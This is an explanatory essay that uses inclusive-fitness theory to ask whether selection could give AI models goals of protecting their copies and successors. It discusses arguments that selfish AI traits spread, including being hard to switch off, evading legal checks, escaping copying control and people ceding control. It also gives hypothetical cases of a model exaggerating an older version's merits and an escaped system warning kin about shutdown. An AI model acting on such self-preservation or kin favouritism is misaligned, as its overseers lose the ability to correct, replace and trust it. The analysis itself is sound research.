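# Inclusive fitness and gene-centred evolution as a model for AI lineage goals

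## Hamilton's rule, the gene's-eye view and copies of an AI model

Inclusive fitness is a measure of evolutionary success that counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced it in 1964 to explain how natural selection could favour animals that give up offspring, or even their lives, to help kin. Hamilton counted copies of genes instead of surviving bodies, an approach Richard Dawkins later made famous as the gene's-eye view of evolution. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply similar reasoning to AI models, which developers copy, modify and replace, and which often run as thousands of identical copies at once. They argue that selection would favour AI systems that protect their copies and descendants, and that AI systems might eventually pursue the survival of their own line as a goal.

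### The sterile worker and Hamilton's rule

A honeybee worker spends her life gathering food, feeding her mother's larvae and defending the nest, and she typically leaves no offspring. Biologists call this altruism, whatever her motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines behaviour as altruistic when it increases the expected number of offspring of others and reduces the organism's own. A sterile worker is the extreme case. Her existence is puzzling because selection favours inherited traits that lead their bearers to leave more offspring, so a trait that leads its bearer to leave none ought to disappear at once.

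The worker's relatives share many of her genes, so an inherited tendency to stay home and help can still pass to the next generation through the queen, and through any of the worker's sisters that become queens, even though the worker never passes it on herself. *Kin Selection*, by Rousset and Lehmann, says that workers help to transmit genes identical to their own that are carried by the queen. Selection through effects on relatives is called kin selection.

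Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, worked out how large the benefit has to be. In its modern form, Hamilton's rule is that a costly helping trait spreads when

*rb > c*

Here *c* is the cost to the actor, the offspring it forgoes by helping, and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, the extra offspring it has because of the help. Cornwallis, in *Inclusive Fitness*, warns that both terms refer to lifetime reproductive success. Substituting food or energy, or counting over a shorter period, leads to confusion about which acts are altruistic.

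The remaining term, *r*, is relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is than the average competitor to carry the actor's heritable trait. It is a statistical quantity, but in ordinary families it takes familiar values: 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. For clones, it is 1.

Suppose an animal gives up one offspring to help a full sibling, and the sibling then raises three more offspring than it otherwise would have. With *r* = 1/2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the left side of the rule is 1.5 and the right side is 1, so a gene for helping in these circumstances spreads. If the sibling gained only two offspring, the two sides would be equal and selection would neither favour nor oppose the gene. If it gained fewer than two, the gene would become less common. Hamilton wrote the same inequality as a ratio, in which the recipient's gain divided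 by the actor's loss must exceed 1/*r*, which is equivalent to *c/b* < *r*. He concluded that in a world governed strictly by the model, nobody would die for one other person, but anybody would die to save more than two brothers.

The derivation rests on assumptions that matter later, such as that costs and benefits simply add together. Under the rule, relatedness alone does not determine whether selection favours helping. Even among clones, where *r* = 1, the benefit to the recipient must exceed the cost to the helper.

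### What inclusive fitness counts

Hamilton's rule applies to a single kind of act, while inclusive fitness covers everything an organism does that affects reproduction. Hamilton calculated inclusive fitness by starting with the number of offspring an individual has, subtracting those it has only because others helped it, and adding back any it lost because others harmed it. He then added the individual's effects on others' reproduction, each multiplied by its relatedness to the one affected. Rubin, in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024), describes this as counting the offspring an organism causes rather than the offspring it has.

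In an invented example, a bird raises three chicks, one of which survives only because a neighbour helped to feed it. Her sister raises four, one of which survives only because the bird helped. The bird's inclusive fitness is 2.5: 2 for the chicks she would have raised unaided, plus 1/2 × 1 for the extra chick her sister raised because of her help.

Adding up everything the relatives produce is a common mistake. In an admittedly simplified account, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* describes inclusive fitness as an individual's own reproductive output plus the weighted output of her kin. By that definition, the bird would score 3 + 1/2 × 4, or 5. This total is too large, and it also can't be used to distinguish a gene for helping from a gene for doing nothing, because a bird that never helped anyone would also score well if she happened to have fertile sisters.

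Each copy of an AI model should be credited only with the difference its own behaviour made to how many related systems exist. For most copies on most days, that difference is close to zero. If a company runs a million copies, it is easy to make the same mistake here and credit each one with the success of all the others.

This accounting does not require an organism to know who its relatives are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help kin, if kin tend to live close together. Birds that feed whatever chick is in their nest follow such a rule, and cuckoos exploit it. Hamilton was careful to write only that, under the model, each organism "appears to be attempting" to maximise its inclusive fitness. Selection produces this appearance by keeping some behaviours and removing others, so the organism need not be attempting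 anything.

### The gene's-eye view

Hamilton's result seems less strange when we count copies of a gene instead of offspring. Suppose the helper in the sibling case carries one copy of a rare gene for helping. Each of its own offspring has a 1/2 chance of inheriting the gene, so giving up one offspring loses half a copy on average. Its sibling has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene and, if it does, a 1/2 chance of passing it to each offspring. Each of the three extra nieces and nephews therefore has a 1/4 chance of inheriting the gene, which adds three quarters of a copy on average. The helper has one fewer offspring, but the next generation contains on average a quarter of a copy more of the gene.

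Two books turned this kind of bookkeeping into a general view of evolution. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American biologist George Williams defined a gene, for evolutionary purposes, as hereditary information on which selection acts several or many times faster than the information changes on its own. This definition does not require DNA, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) notes. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins built on Williams and Hamilton and used the broader word "replicator", which he later defined as anything in the universe of which copies are made. A successful replicator lasts a long time in the form of copies, produces many of them, and is copied accurately.

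The AI argument needs a slightly narrower sense of "replicator", meaning anything that some process copies and whose own nature affects how often the copying happens. A photocopier can copy a blank sheet, but the sheet fails the second condition because nothing about it would make anyone want more copies.

Dawkins contrasted replicators with vehicles, which are entities such as organisms that carry replicators and interact with the environment as single units. His 1982 definition, quoted in *Units and Levels of Selection* (2008), likens a vehicle to "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators that ride inside it". The philosopher David Hull's near-equivalent term is "interactor". A worker bee is a vehicle that can leave no offspring and still help spread the replicators she carries, because other vehicles carry copies of them.

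The gene's-eye view is mathematically equivalent to one in which individual organisms behave as if to maximise their inclusive fitness. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in The Brains Blog's *2. Relatedness and altruism*, calls inclusive fitness theory a hybrid of gene-level and organism-level thinking. Costs and benefits fall on organisms, while relatedness depends on their genes. Applying the theory to AI therefore requires identifying both something that plays the part of the gene and something that acts and bears the costs.

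### What a copy of an AI model is

Training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine how an AI model responds to input. The trained model is stored as a file of these weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. No animal can do this with its genome, and only some organisms come close.

An instance is one running copy of the model, such as a single conversation or an agent working on a task. Two instances with the same weights can behave very differently because they have different instructions and other text in their context. In ordinary use, what an instance works out during its task does not change the weights. But if developers train on records of these sessions, some of what an instance did can shape later models.

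Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite OpenAI's report of running about 10,000 AI agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem about fluid flow. They point out that instances sharing weights and infrastructure can fail together, much as a crop of clones can die of one disease.

Kinship between models is harder to define when they are not exact copies. A fine-tuned variant is made by training an existing model further, say on legal documents, which changes its weights somewhat. In distillation, developers train a new model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of an older one. The new model may imitate the old one closely while having none of its weights. A successor is a later model that takes over an earlier one's role. Developers may train it from scratch, in which case its link to its predecessor may consist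 of shared data, shared methods, or code and training examples that the older model wrote.

Here, a lineage is a set of AI systems linked by copying, fine-tuning, distillation or one system designing another. The definition deliberately doesn't specify how strong a link must be. Two models that one company sells under the same brand name belong to the same lineage only if one of them contributed to making the other, even though everyday language would group them together.

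### Lineage goals

A lineage goal is a goal for systems related to the agent to survive or spread, rather than for the running instance itself to do so. If an agent with a goal about "me, this instance" discovered that its developers would retire its model next week, it would try to keep its own process running. A copy of its weights on a distant server would not serve that goal, because the copy would be a different instance. An agent with a lineage goal might let its own process stop without resistance, provided the weights survived somewhere or the replacement was a relative.

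Lineage goals can also differ from one another. Fine-tuning is a threat to an agent that aims to preserve its exact weights, but an agent that wants descendants might see it as reproduction. An agent that protects its successor only so that the successor can finish the job has no lineage goal in this sense, because its goal is to get the job done.

A model's "self-preservation" could mean preserving the instance, the weights or something wider. Evidence that a model acted to preserve one of these is weak evidence that it would act to preserve the others.

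### The argument in steps

The case for expecting lineage goals in AI runs as follows.

1. AI systems vary, and they pass on their traits to the systems that people or machines derive from them.
2. Some systems leave more copies and descendants than others, partly because of those traits.
3. Related systems affect one another's copying.
4. So traits that lead a system to help its relatives will spread.
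5. So AI systems will come to have lineage goals.

The first two premises are the standard conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks (2023) defends them for AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Companies use many models for different purposes, they copy the designs that work, and the less successful designs fade away. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could be very short, minutes long in the extreme case, so evolutionary change could be fast. He expects the most influential AI systems to be selfish, in the sense of pursuing their own interests with little regard for humans. He doesn't think kin selection would improve this outcome for humans, because it would make AI systems nepotistic towards one another.

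Lo and Zhao start from much the same premises but reach a more conditional conclusion. In their model, doing useful work for people slows an AI system's replication in normal times. If people then preferentially restore the helpful systems after a shared failure, helpfulness can win out over the long run. So which traits selection among lineages favours depends on what gets a system copied, and at present people have a great deal of influence over that.

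The disagreement is a good reason to test the premises one at a time. The premise that AI systems pass on traits is true in a loose sense, but applying the theory requires specifying whether the weights, the behaviour or the training recipe is copied. The premise that some systems leave more descendants because of their traits leaves open who decides what to copy. This matters because animal breeding and evolution in the wild both satisfy the premise but can produce very different animals. The last premise is that related systems affect one another's copying. Here, relatedness must be measured relative to the systems they compete with. If every competitor is an identical copy, helping a copy gives the helping trait no advantage.

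The first three premises do not establish the step to helping traits, which also requires the benefit, weighted by relatedness, to exceed the cost. This condition can fail when relatives compete for the same limited computing power or customers. Hamilton (1964) faced a version of this problem in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, because free-living clonal organisms, with relatedness near 1, seemed to compete almost as hard as sexual ones. Helping traits might still spread through competition between lineages, if those whose members help one another outlast the rest, but that requires a separate model.

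Biology offers the least guidance on the last step, from a helping trait to a goal. Lo and Zhao state that systems whose behaviour supports more replication can become more common without any intention to reproduce. A worker bee helps spread copies of her genes by feeding larvae, but this is no reason to think she has a view about her genes. An AI system could likewise have a habit that favours its relatives, such as rating text in its own style more highly when it grades training data, without having any aim that concerns them. To show a lineage goal, someone would have to find that the system changes its behaviour when a different action would serve its relatives better.

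## Deciding what counts as the replicator and the vehicle in an AI system

The first premise of the case for lineage goals is that AI systems pass on their traits. How this happens in animals is fairly clear, since parents pass genes, but not bodies, to their offspring. AI developers copy several things, including weights, prompts, code and training data, and can copy some without the others. A developer can delete a model's weights but reuse its training data, or give a new model the old one's name and manner of speaking. So when AI systems are said to make "copies of themselves", the phrase could mean several things.

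### Tests for a replicator

Dawkins's marks of a successful replicator are longevity, fecundity (the number of copies) and copying fidelity. Longevity is a property of the information, not of any physical object. A gene loses half its material at each replication, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and only the sequence persists. Similarly, the drive that stores a weights file will fail within years, but backups can preserve the weights. A replicator also doesn't have to copy itself unaided. DNA needs elaborate cellular machinery and would do nothing on a glass slide, so needing computers and engineers does not disqualify a weights file.

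Dawkins added two distinctions, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) summarise in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. An active replicator influences its own chances of replication, as the AI argument requires, while a passive one, such as a stretch of DNA that the cell never reads, does not. A germ-line replicator, such as a gene in an egg cell, could be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, while the same gene in a skin cell is a dead-end replicator because it can go through only a limited number of cell divisions. Adaptations can build up over many generations only in replicators that are both active and germ-line, because selection cannot act on passive replicators and its results disappear when a dead-end line stops.

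We also need a test for what counts as the vehicle. In Dawkins's early account, replicators both produced copies and influenced their own survival. *Units and Levels of Selection* describes how Hull separated these roles in 1980, keeping "replicator" for what passes on its structure and using "interactor" for something, such as an individual deer, that interacts as a whole with its environment. Hull's term suits AI better than "vehicle" because a model's weights do not build the servers that run them, and an interactor can have any causal connection to the replicators whose success it affects, whether or not they built it.

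The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes the more basic objection that evolution by natural selection doesn't require replicators. It requires only reproducers, which are things that produce new things of the same kind, and the offspring need only resemble their parents somewhat more than they resemble the rest of the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two asexual parents, one of size 0.75 that has three offspring and one of size 1 that has four. The first parent's offspring average 0.85 and the second's average 0.9, so the gap shrinks from 0.25 between the parents to 0.05 between the two groups of offspring. Although most of the offspring differ in size from their parent, the population's average size still rises, from 0.875 to about 0.879. Selection therefore works even when inheritance is poor, but more slowly. With perfect copying, the average would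 have risen to about 0.893, an increase five times as large.

Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes reproducers by how they reproduce. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because it uses its own machinery. Viruses and chromosomes are "scaffolded" reproducers, which depend on something else to reproduce them. Current AI systems are scaffolded, and their scaffolding includes companies with their own plans.

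### Five candidates

The table applies these tests to five things that might play the part of the gene.

| Candidate | What would be its vehicle | Does its behaviour or effect change how often people copy it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Running instances and the services built on them | Yes: people run and fine-tune models that perform well | Active replicator, and germ-line if someone might train from it |
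| Instance | None, since it is a vehicle itself | It affects copying of the weights, seldom of its own state | Vehicle |
| Prompt or persona | Any instance that receives it, on any capable model | Yes: people reuse and share prompts that work | Active replicator, only loosely tied to the weights |
| Training recipe | The models it produces | Yes, after a delay: developers reuse what worked | Its parts are replicators; the whole seldom is |
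| Product line | Whatever models carry the name at the time | Success makes it grow but seldom multiplies it | Not a replicator |

The weights file is the strongest candidate for the replicator. Dawkins thought that the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction breaks up anything much longer than a gene, but that the entire genome of an asexual organism could count as one replicator. A weights file resembles such a genome because people normally copy it whole. However, file copying may be too accurate for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that selection needs accurate but imperfect replication, since perfect copying would produce no new variants. They cite a rate of at most about one mutation per ten billion DNA base pairs per generation in organisms whose cells have nuclei, and ask where the mutations in AI would come from. New variants probably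 come from training, when developers change the weights, usually on purpose.

An instance is not a replicator because, like the organisms Dawkins excluded, it does not pass on changes in its own structure. A lizard that loses its tail still has offspring with tails, and an instance that works out a clever method during a task normally leaves the weights unchanged. Instances are possible interactors, but not the only ones. A customer chooses a service that combines a model with a prompt, tools, filters and a price, and may drop it because the servers are slow. Godfrey-Smith counts a population as less typically Darwinian when success depends less on the individuals' own features, so the evolution of AI models is slightly less Darwinian when a good sales team contributes to their success.

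A persona is a character that a model plays, and developers or users can often specify it in a page of text. This text is easy to copy exactly, and people have reason to pass on versions that work. People can also use it with another company's model, so its history can become entirely separate from that of any set of weights. The persona is then more like a song, or a virus that can infect several host species, than like a gene.

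The training recipe consists of the data, the code and the architecture (the layout of the network that training fills with numbers). It matters most when developers train a successor from scratch. But developers rarely reuse a recipe unchanged. They take an architecture from one project, a dataset from another and a training method from a rival's paper. As Dawkins reasoned about sexual reproduction, the more mixing there is, the smaller the unit that survives it. The replicators here would be individual datasets and techniques, which no single model "has" in the way an animal has its genes.

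A product line is mostly a name and a budget. One version replaces another, and the line grows or shrinks without producing daughter lines. Similarly, Boudry and Friederich mention empires as a marginal case of natural selection because empires grow at different rates but have no clear moments of reproduction.

The choice of replicator changes what counts as helping a relative. Suppose a company retires a model and trains a successor from scratch, using the same data and persona. This ends the line of weights but copies the persona and most of the training recipe. An argument based on exact copies of weights therefore doesn't support loyalty to the successor, which needs a separate argument that treats the persona or the recipe as the replicator.

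### Body cells, germ line and a leaky barrier

If the weights are the replicator, the nearest biological parallels are clonal organisms and sterile workers. Some aphids combine the two, living in colonies of clones where soldiers defend the rest and never breed. Most instances of an AI model stop when their task is done and, like skin and liver cells, leave no descendants. Developers store a few versions of the weights, called checkpoints, and the one they choose as the starting point for further training acts as the germ line.

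The parallel needs some care, because whether a replicator is germ-line depends on its potential to leave descendants. Freitas and Merkle quote the philosopher Robert Brandon's example of a gene in a sperm cell that never fertilises an egg, which is still a germ-line replicator. The copy of the weights on a running server is identical to the copy in storage, and an engineer could start the next round of training from either one. So both copies of the weights are germ-line, and the dead end is the instance, including its context and unfinished tasks.

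Intense selection inside a body can leave almost nothing to the next generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of B-cells, the immune cells that produce antibodies. Their genes mutate at very high rates, and cells that happen to recognise an invader multiply. Repeated rounds improve the match, but this adaptation disappears when the animal dies. In some species mothers pass on a little of the acquired immune machinery, but the offspring soon lose it. A group of AI agents might adapt similarly, by trying many approaches to a problem and keeping notes on the ones that succeed. The comparison with B-cells works well if someone deletes the notes when the project ends.

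The barrier between body and germ line breaks down in an AI system if developers use instances' notes or transcripts in later training. Reinforcement learning works by training on what instances did. Instances attempt tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers therefore decide how much the behaviour of instances changes the weights that later instances run on.

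This weakens one of the clonal model's most useful predictions. Biologists expect body cells to cooperate largely because a body cell has no line of descent beyond the body, so its genes can reach the next generation only through the germ cells. But an instance can influence later weights through its own transcript, which reflects its prompt and its particular experiences as well as the weights it shares with every other copy. So a trait that one instance acquired, and that the other copies lack, might be passed on.

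### Subliminal learning

Some experiments have produced exactly this kind of inheritance through training data in which no reader would notice the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters give a "teacher" model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) telling it that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to owls and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the numbers. The student has never seen the prompt, but when asked for its favourite animal it names owls more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and written-out reasoning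 in place of numbers.

The teacher and the student start with the same weights, so the owl preference exists only in the teacher's context. Fine-tuning turns it into a change in the student's weights, which in biological terms is the inheritance of an acquired character.

Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between models with independent starting points, and they offered a mathematical reason. When the student and teacher begin from the same initial weights, a small training step toward imitating the teacher's output, on any subject, tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. This made the effect look like inheritance restricted to kin. Blank and colleagues explained it in more detail, finding that the owl-type prompt acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning installs a similar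 vector in the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Different models represent concepts differently, so a vector with one meaning in the teacher need not have that meaning in an unrelated student.

In later experiments, shared ancestry greatly increased transfer but was not necessary for it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common, mostly using Pythia, a family of small research models. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student had. When teacher and student came from the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. For Pythia models that differed in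 both their initial weights and the order of their training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred in 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo, a family with a different architecture.

Among the OLMo models, sharing initial weights gave no clear advantage once the training text differed. Pairs with the same training text but different initial weights did somewhat better. Ancestry mattered even less when Tang and colleagues changed the training method so that the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher transmitted more than a teacher made from the student's own base model. Developers use this kind of distillation to train real models, so this result may be the more relevant one.

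Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one test, students trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when that prompt was present, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. However, their models were far smaller and had not been trained as chat assistants, and some of the strongest transfer between different models came after training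 long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

A student model doesn't always inherit the teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that students often came to prefer a colour related to the teacher's, with these transfers forming clusters. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the effect to models that process images, using preferences for animals and faces, and found that its strength varied with the preference and the model. This is inheritance in Godfrey-Smith's loose sense, in which offspring resemble their parents without being copies of them.

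A preference for owls is also much simpler than a disposition to help one's relatives. Blank and colleagues found that when a steering vector failed to imitate a prompt's effect, students did not pick up the prompted trait, and some of these traits were simple preferences, such as for frogs or giraffes. A disposition to favour copies of oneself would require recognising them and identifying what would benefit them. It may be too complicated to pass through lists of numbers, but these experiments did not test this.

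### Retraining, borrowing and redesign

Leaks into training data add a channel of inheritance, but other features of AI development weaken inheritance, most importantly retraining. A wolf with an unwelcome gene keeps it for life, so selection can reduce the gene's frequency only through differences in survival and breeding. If developers dislike a model's disposition, they can train it out and keep using the model, so the lineage continues without the disposition.

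Retraining can swamp selection. Suppose a fifth of the models in use have some disposition, and people make 10% more copies of those models than of the others. Copying alone would raise the share from 20% to about 21.6%. If retraining then removed the disposition from half the models that had it, the share would fall to about 10.8%. The disposition would not meet Williams's definition of a gene, because it changes faster than selection can act on it. The weights as a whole may therefore persist well enough to count as a replicator even if the trait that matters to the argument does not.

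This limit depends on how well developers can find and remove the disposition. Retraining would do little against a trait nobody had noticed, and it could introduce one into many lineages at once. In either case, the number of relatives a model had helped would not explain the result.

Traits also pass sideways between lineages, as when bacteria exchange genes with unrelated bacteria. AI companies adopt one another's published methods, hire one another's staff and train on text from other companies' models. Boudry and Friederich argue that as this borrowing increases, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". That is a little too strong from the gene's-eye view, which also applies to genes that jump between species. A technique that spreads from one company to the next can be a successful replicator. But borrowing is a problem for lineages, because the benefits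 of a useful trait no longer stay within the family that first had it, and two models can closely resemble each other without sharing an ancestor.

Finally, a successor may be a new design. Boudry and Friederich contrast the small, mostly undirected changes of typical Darwinian evolution with engineering, such as aircraft design, in which designers who partly understand the system can predict the effects of a change and make large leaps. The same contrast would apply if an AI model did the designing. The new system would belong to the older model's lineage by the definition used here, but the older model would choose the new system's traits and, unlike a gene, could choose traits it lacks itself.

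### What similarity between generations can support

Hendrycks replies that natural selection requires only that each generation of AI systems resemble the one before, and he lists many ways this can happen. Developers can modify an existing model, new systems can imitate old ones, and models trained from scratch still reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. He adds that the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations, requires similarity but not copying or reproduction.

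He is right on the narrow point that tangled ancestry and frequent redesign do not exempt AI from evolution, and Godfrey-Smith's argument supports him. In the example of the two parents, there is selection and the average changes, even though inheritance is poor.

The concession makes it harder to reason about AI models as biologists reason about genes, however. The sibling argument counted copies lost and gained. When models merely resemble their predecessors, there may be no copies to count, and whoever applies Hamilton's rule has to choose a trait and measure how well it passes from one system to the next. If it passes on poorly, selection changes it less per generation, as in the example, where the average moved only a fifth as far. The Price equation also separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes during transmission, which include retraining and redesign. Where those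 changes dominate, a developer's intentions will predict the next generation better than the previous generation's success at spreading will.

Similarity between generations also doesn't identify a beneficiary. The gene's-eye view explains a worker bee's sacrifice by its benefit to genes that outlast her and exist in other bodies. Two successive models may be alike in their tone, their coding ability and half their training data, but we can't tell from this which of these things an earlier model's helpful behaviour would be "for".

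Identifying a clear replicator may still add little to an explanation. Boudry and Friederich observe that we could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cleverly manipulating breeders with floppy ears and soft fur. This description is accurate but adds nothing, because the breeders' preferences already explain the ears. They argue that talk of selfish replicators is most useful when no other agent with intentions is doing the selecting.

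## Finding out who or what decides which systems are copied

In AI, people use the word "selection" for at least three processes. Training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Developers, buyers and users choose which models to run, keep and build on, much as dog breeders choose which dogs have puppies. If AI systems copied themselves without permission, they would compete for computers to run on without a breeder choosing among them, as wolves compete in the wild. A disposition to help related systems could do well under one of these processes and badly under another.

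### When helping a relative leads to more copies

Training adjusts one set of weights rather than selecting among a population of rivals. *What Does AI Want?*, by the philosopher Boudry, quotes the engineer Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and not on whole systems whose survival is at risk. Training makes helping more common only if the grader rewards it. If developers train a team of instances and give each one the team's score, training will strengthen helping, even if nobody ever copies the model again. If the grader scores each instance separately, time spent helping others usually lowers an instance's own score, and the habit weakens.

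People's choices affect how many copies exist. Suppose a coding agent leaves clear notes for the next instance that takes over its job. The customers get better software, so they rent more copies. Helping a copy has led to more copying, but only because the customers liked the software, and they would have liked it just as much if the notes had helped an agent from a rival company. Their choice therefore favours good teamwork and gives no advantage to a model that helps only its relatives.

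Favouritism is less likely to spread if customers would dislike it. For example, a company might ask a model whether to retire an older version of it, and the model might exaggerate the older version's merits. If the company notices, it will probably train the habit out or drop the model. If it doesn't notice, the older version runs for longer, but this spreads the habit only if the older version shares it and the extra months lead to more models that have it. The older version may also be taking a place that would otherwise go to a successor, which is also a relative of the model.

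Hamilton's rule applies most straightforwardly when systems copy themselves, because the number of copies then depends on what the systems do for one another, not on what customers or anyone else thinks of it. For example, an escaped system that warned others of its kind about a shutdown could directly increase the number of surviving systems that give such warnings.

### Hendrycks's case for worry

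In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for a population to evolve by natural selection. Its members must differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Those differences must lead to different rates of survival and reproduction. Fitness must be heritable, so that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same. Hendrycks calls these conditions variation, differential fitness and retention. They do not refer to genes or specify who does the selecting.

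He argues that AI development meets the condition of retention because each generation of models resembles the last. He expects variation because armies and companies will want different things from their AI systems, many agents can work in parallel where one would have to take tasks in turn, and a varied population is less likely to fail all at once. For differential fitness, he compares AI models to products, which spread when they sell well and which competitors then imitate, as TikTok's rivals did with its short videos. He also uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. People stopped using Internet Explorer after it became slow and incompatible with newer sites. Chrome spread, and Microsoft then built its next browser, Edge, on the technology that underlies Chrome.

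Hendrycks lists several traits that could get an AI system copied, including being useful, merely seeming useful, and being hard to switch off. If two systems do the same work, a company is more likely to keep the one it has built into its daily operations, because removing it would cause trouble. A system that gains influence and resources will also be better at its owner's tasks, which makes the owner more likely to keep it.

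Hendrycks argues from this that selfish traits would spread. He uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends, and he includes favouring one's kin. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would spread less than the killers' genes. In his business example, one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it will tend to make more money and other companies will copy it.

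Hendrycks argues that competition also leads people to give up control. After an AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, a company will start to give it vaguer instructions, and then access to bank accounts and power over staff. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. Eventually AI systems develop the next AI systems, and the original designers' intentions no longer matter much. Hendrycks doubts that reciprocity would then protect people, because they would have little to offer in return.

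The argument depends on people losing control of copying partway through. Until then, somebody chooses which systems are copied at every step. The law-breaking agent spreads because its owner likes the profits and doesn't look closely at where they come from. Hendrycks acknowledges that selfish systems would be more likely to take control away from people, and that less human control would in turn allow more selfishness. But this process has to start while people are still choosing, so a lot depends on how well they choose.

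His list of traits also supports lineage goals less than it may seem to. A model that has made itself hard to replace is also hard for its own successor to replace, so selection for staying in place could put a model in conflict with its newer relatives.

### Emulations that are loyal to their copies

Carl Shulman's paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives an older and more direct argument for expecting loyalty between copies. Emulations are hypothetical programs that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. They would be easy to copy, and the copies would have separate experiences. Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, and he called these groups superorganisms.

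Suppose a job needs a thousand workers for one day. A group whose members accept deletion that evening can make a thousand copies of its best worker and pay for one day of computing. If every copy insists on continuing to run, the group has to support a thousand workers indefinitely, and it will lose the contract to a group whose copies accept deletion.

The economist Robin Hanson described a society of copied people in *The Age of Em* (2016). Most of the population are copies of a small number of very productive people. All the copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders.

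Both scenarios start with human minds, which normally don't want to die. Loyalty to its copies matters a great deal to such a mind because it gives the mind a reason to accept deletion. An AI model may not need such a reason, since instances already stop when their task is done, and developers did not have to breed loyalty into them for this to happen.

Who makes the copies also matters. If employers do, they will want teams that cooperate, but they might be wary of a team whose first loyalty was to its own clan. If a clan owns its computers and decides when to add members, its members' loyalty leads directly to more copies of loyal members. So Shulman's argument applies best to AI systems that control their own copying.

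### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think very little follows from this. They point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and they use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" to show how. This is an abstract chart with an axis for each relevant feature of a population, such as copying accuracy. They care most about the axis for how far intelligent agents direct the process. Agents can design the variants or choose among them, and Boudry and Friederich think choosing matters more. A breeder who picks the parents decides how the breed changes, even if mutations are random.

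Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Domesticated animals that escape and breed as they like have gone feral. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. According to Boudry and Friederich, AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release.

Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. Breeders selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack humans, or at least prevent them from breeding. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds are close to the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. He shows that AI models undergo it in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes dog breeding, and then draws conclusions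 that hold only when selection is blind. In an appendix, Hendrycks wrote that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. That is fair when the question is whether a population is evolving, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting whether its members will be aggressive.

This reply is less reassuring than the word "domesticated" suggests. Breeders also produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich say that an army could domesticate AI systems for killing. If their argument is right, a system's traits will follow the wishes of whoever selects it, and those wishes could be terrible.

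People can also select for traits they do not want. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works deliberately towards a trait, from unconscious selection, in which people simply favour some animals over others. Hendrycks's software that is hard to remove would be a product of unconscious selection. No manager wants such software, but every manager who puts off the trouble of removing it lets it last longer. Boudry and Friederich concede something similar in discussing how poorly engineers understand the inner workings of AI models. Plant breeders worked without knowing genetics, and potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident.

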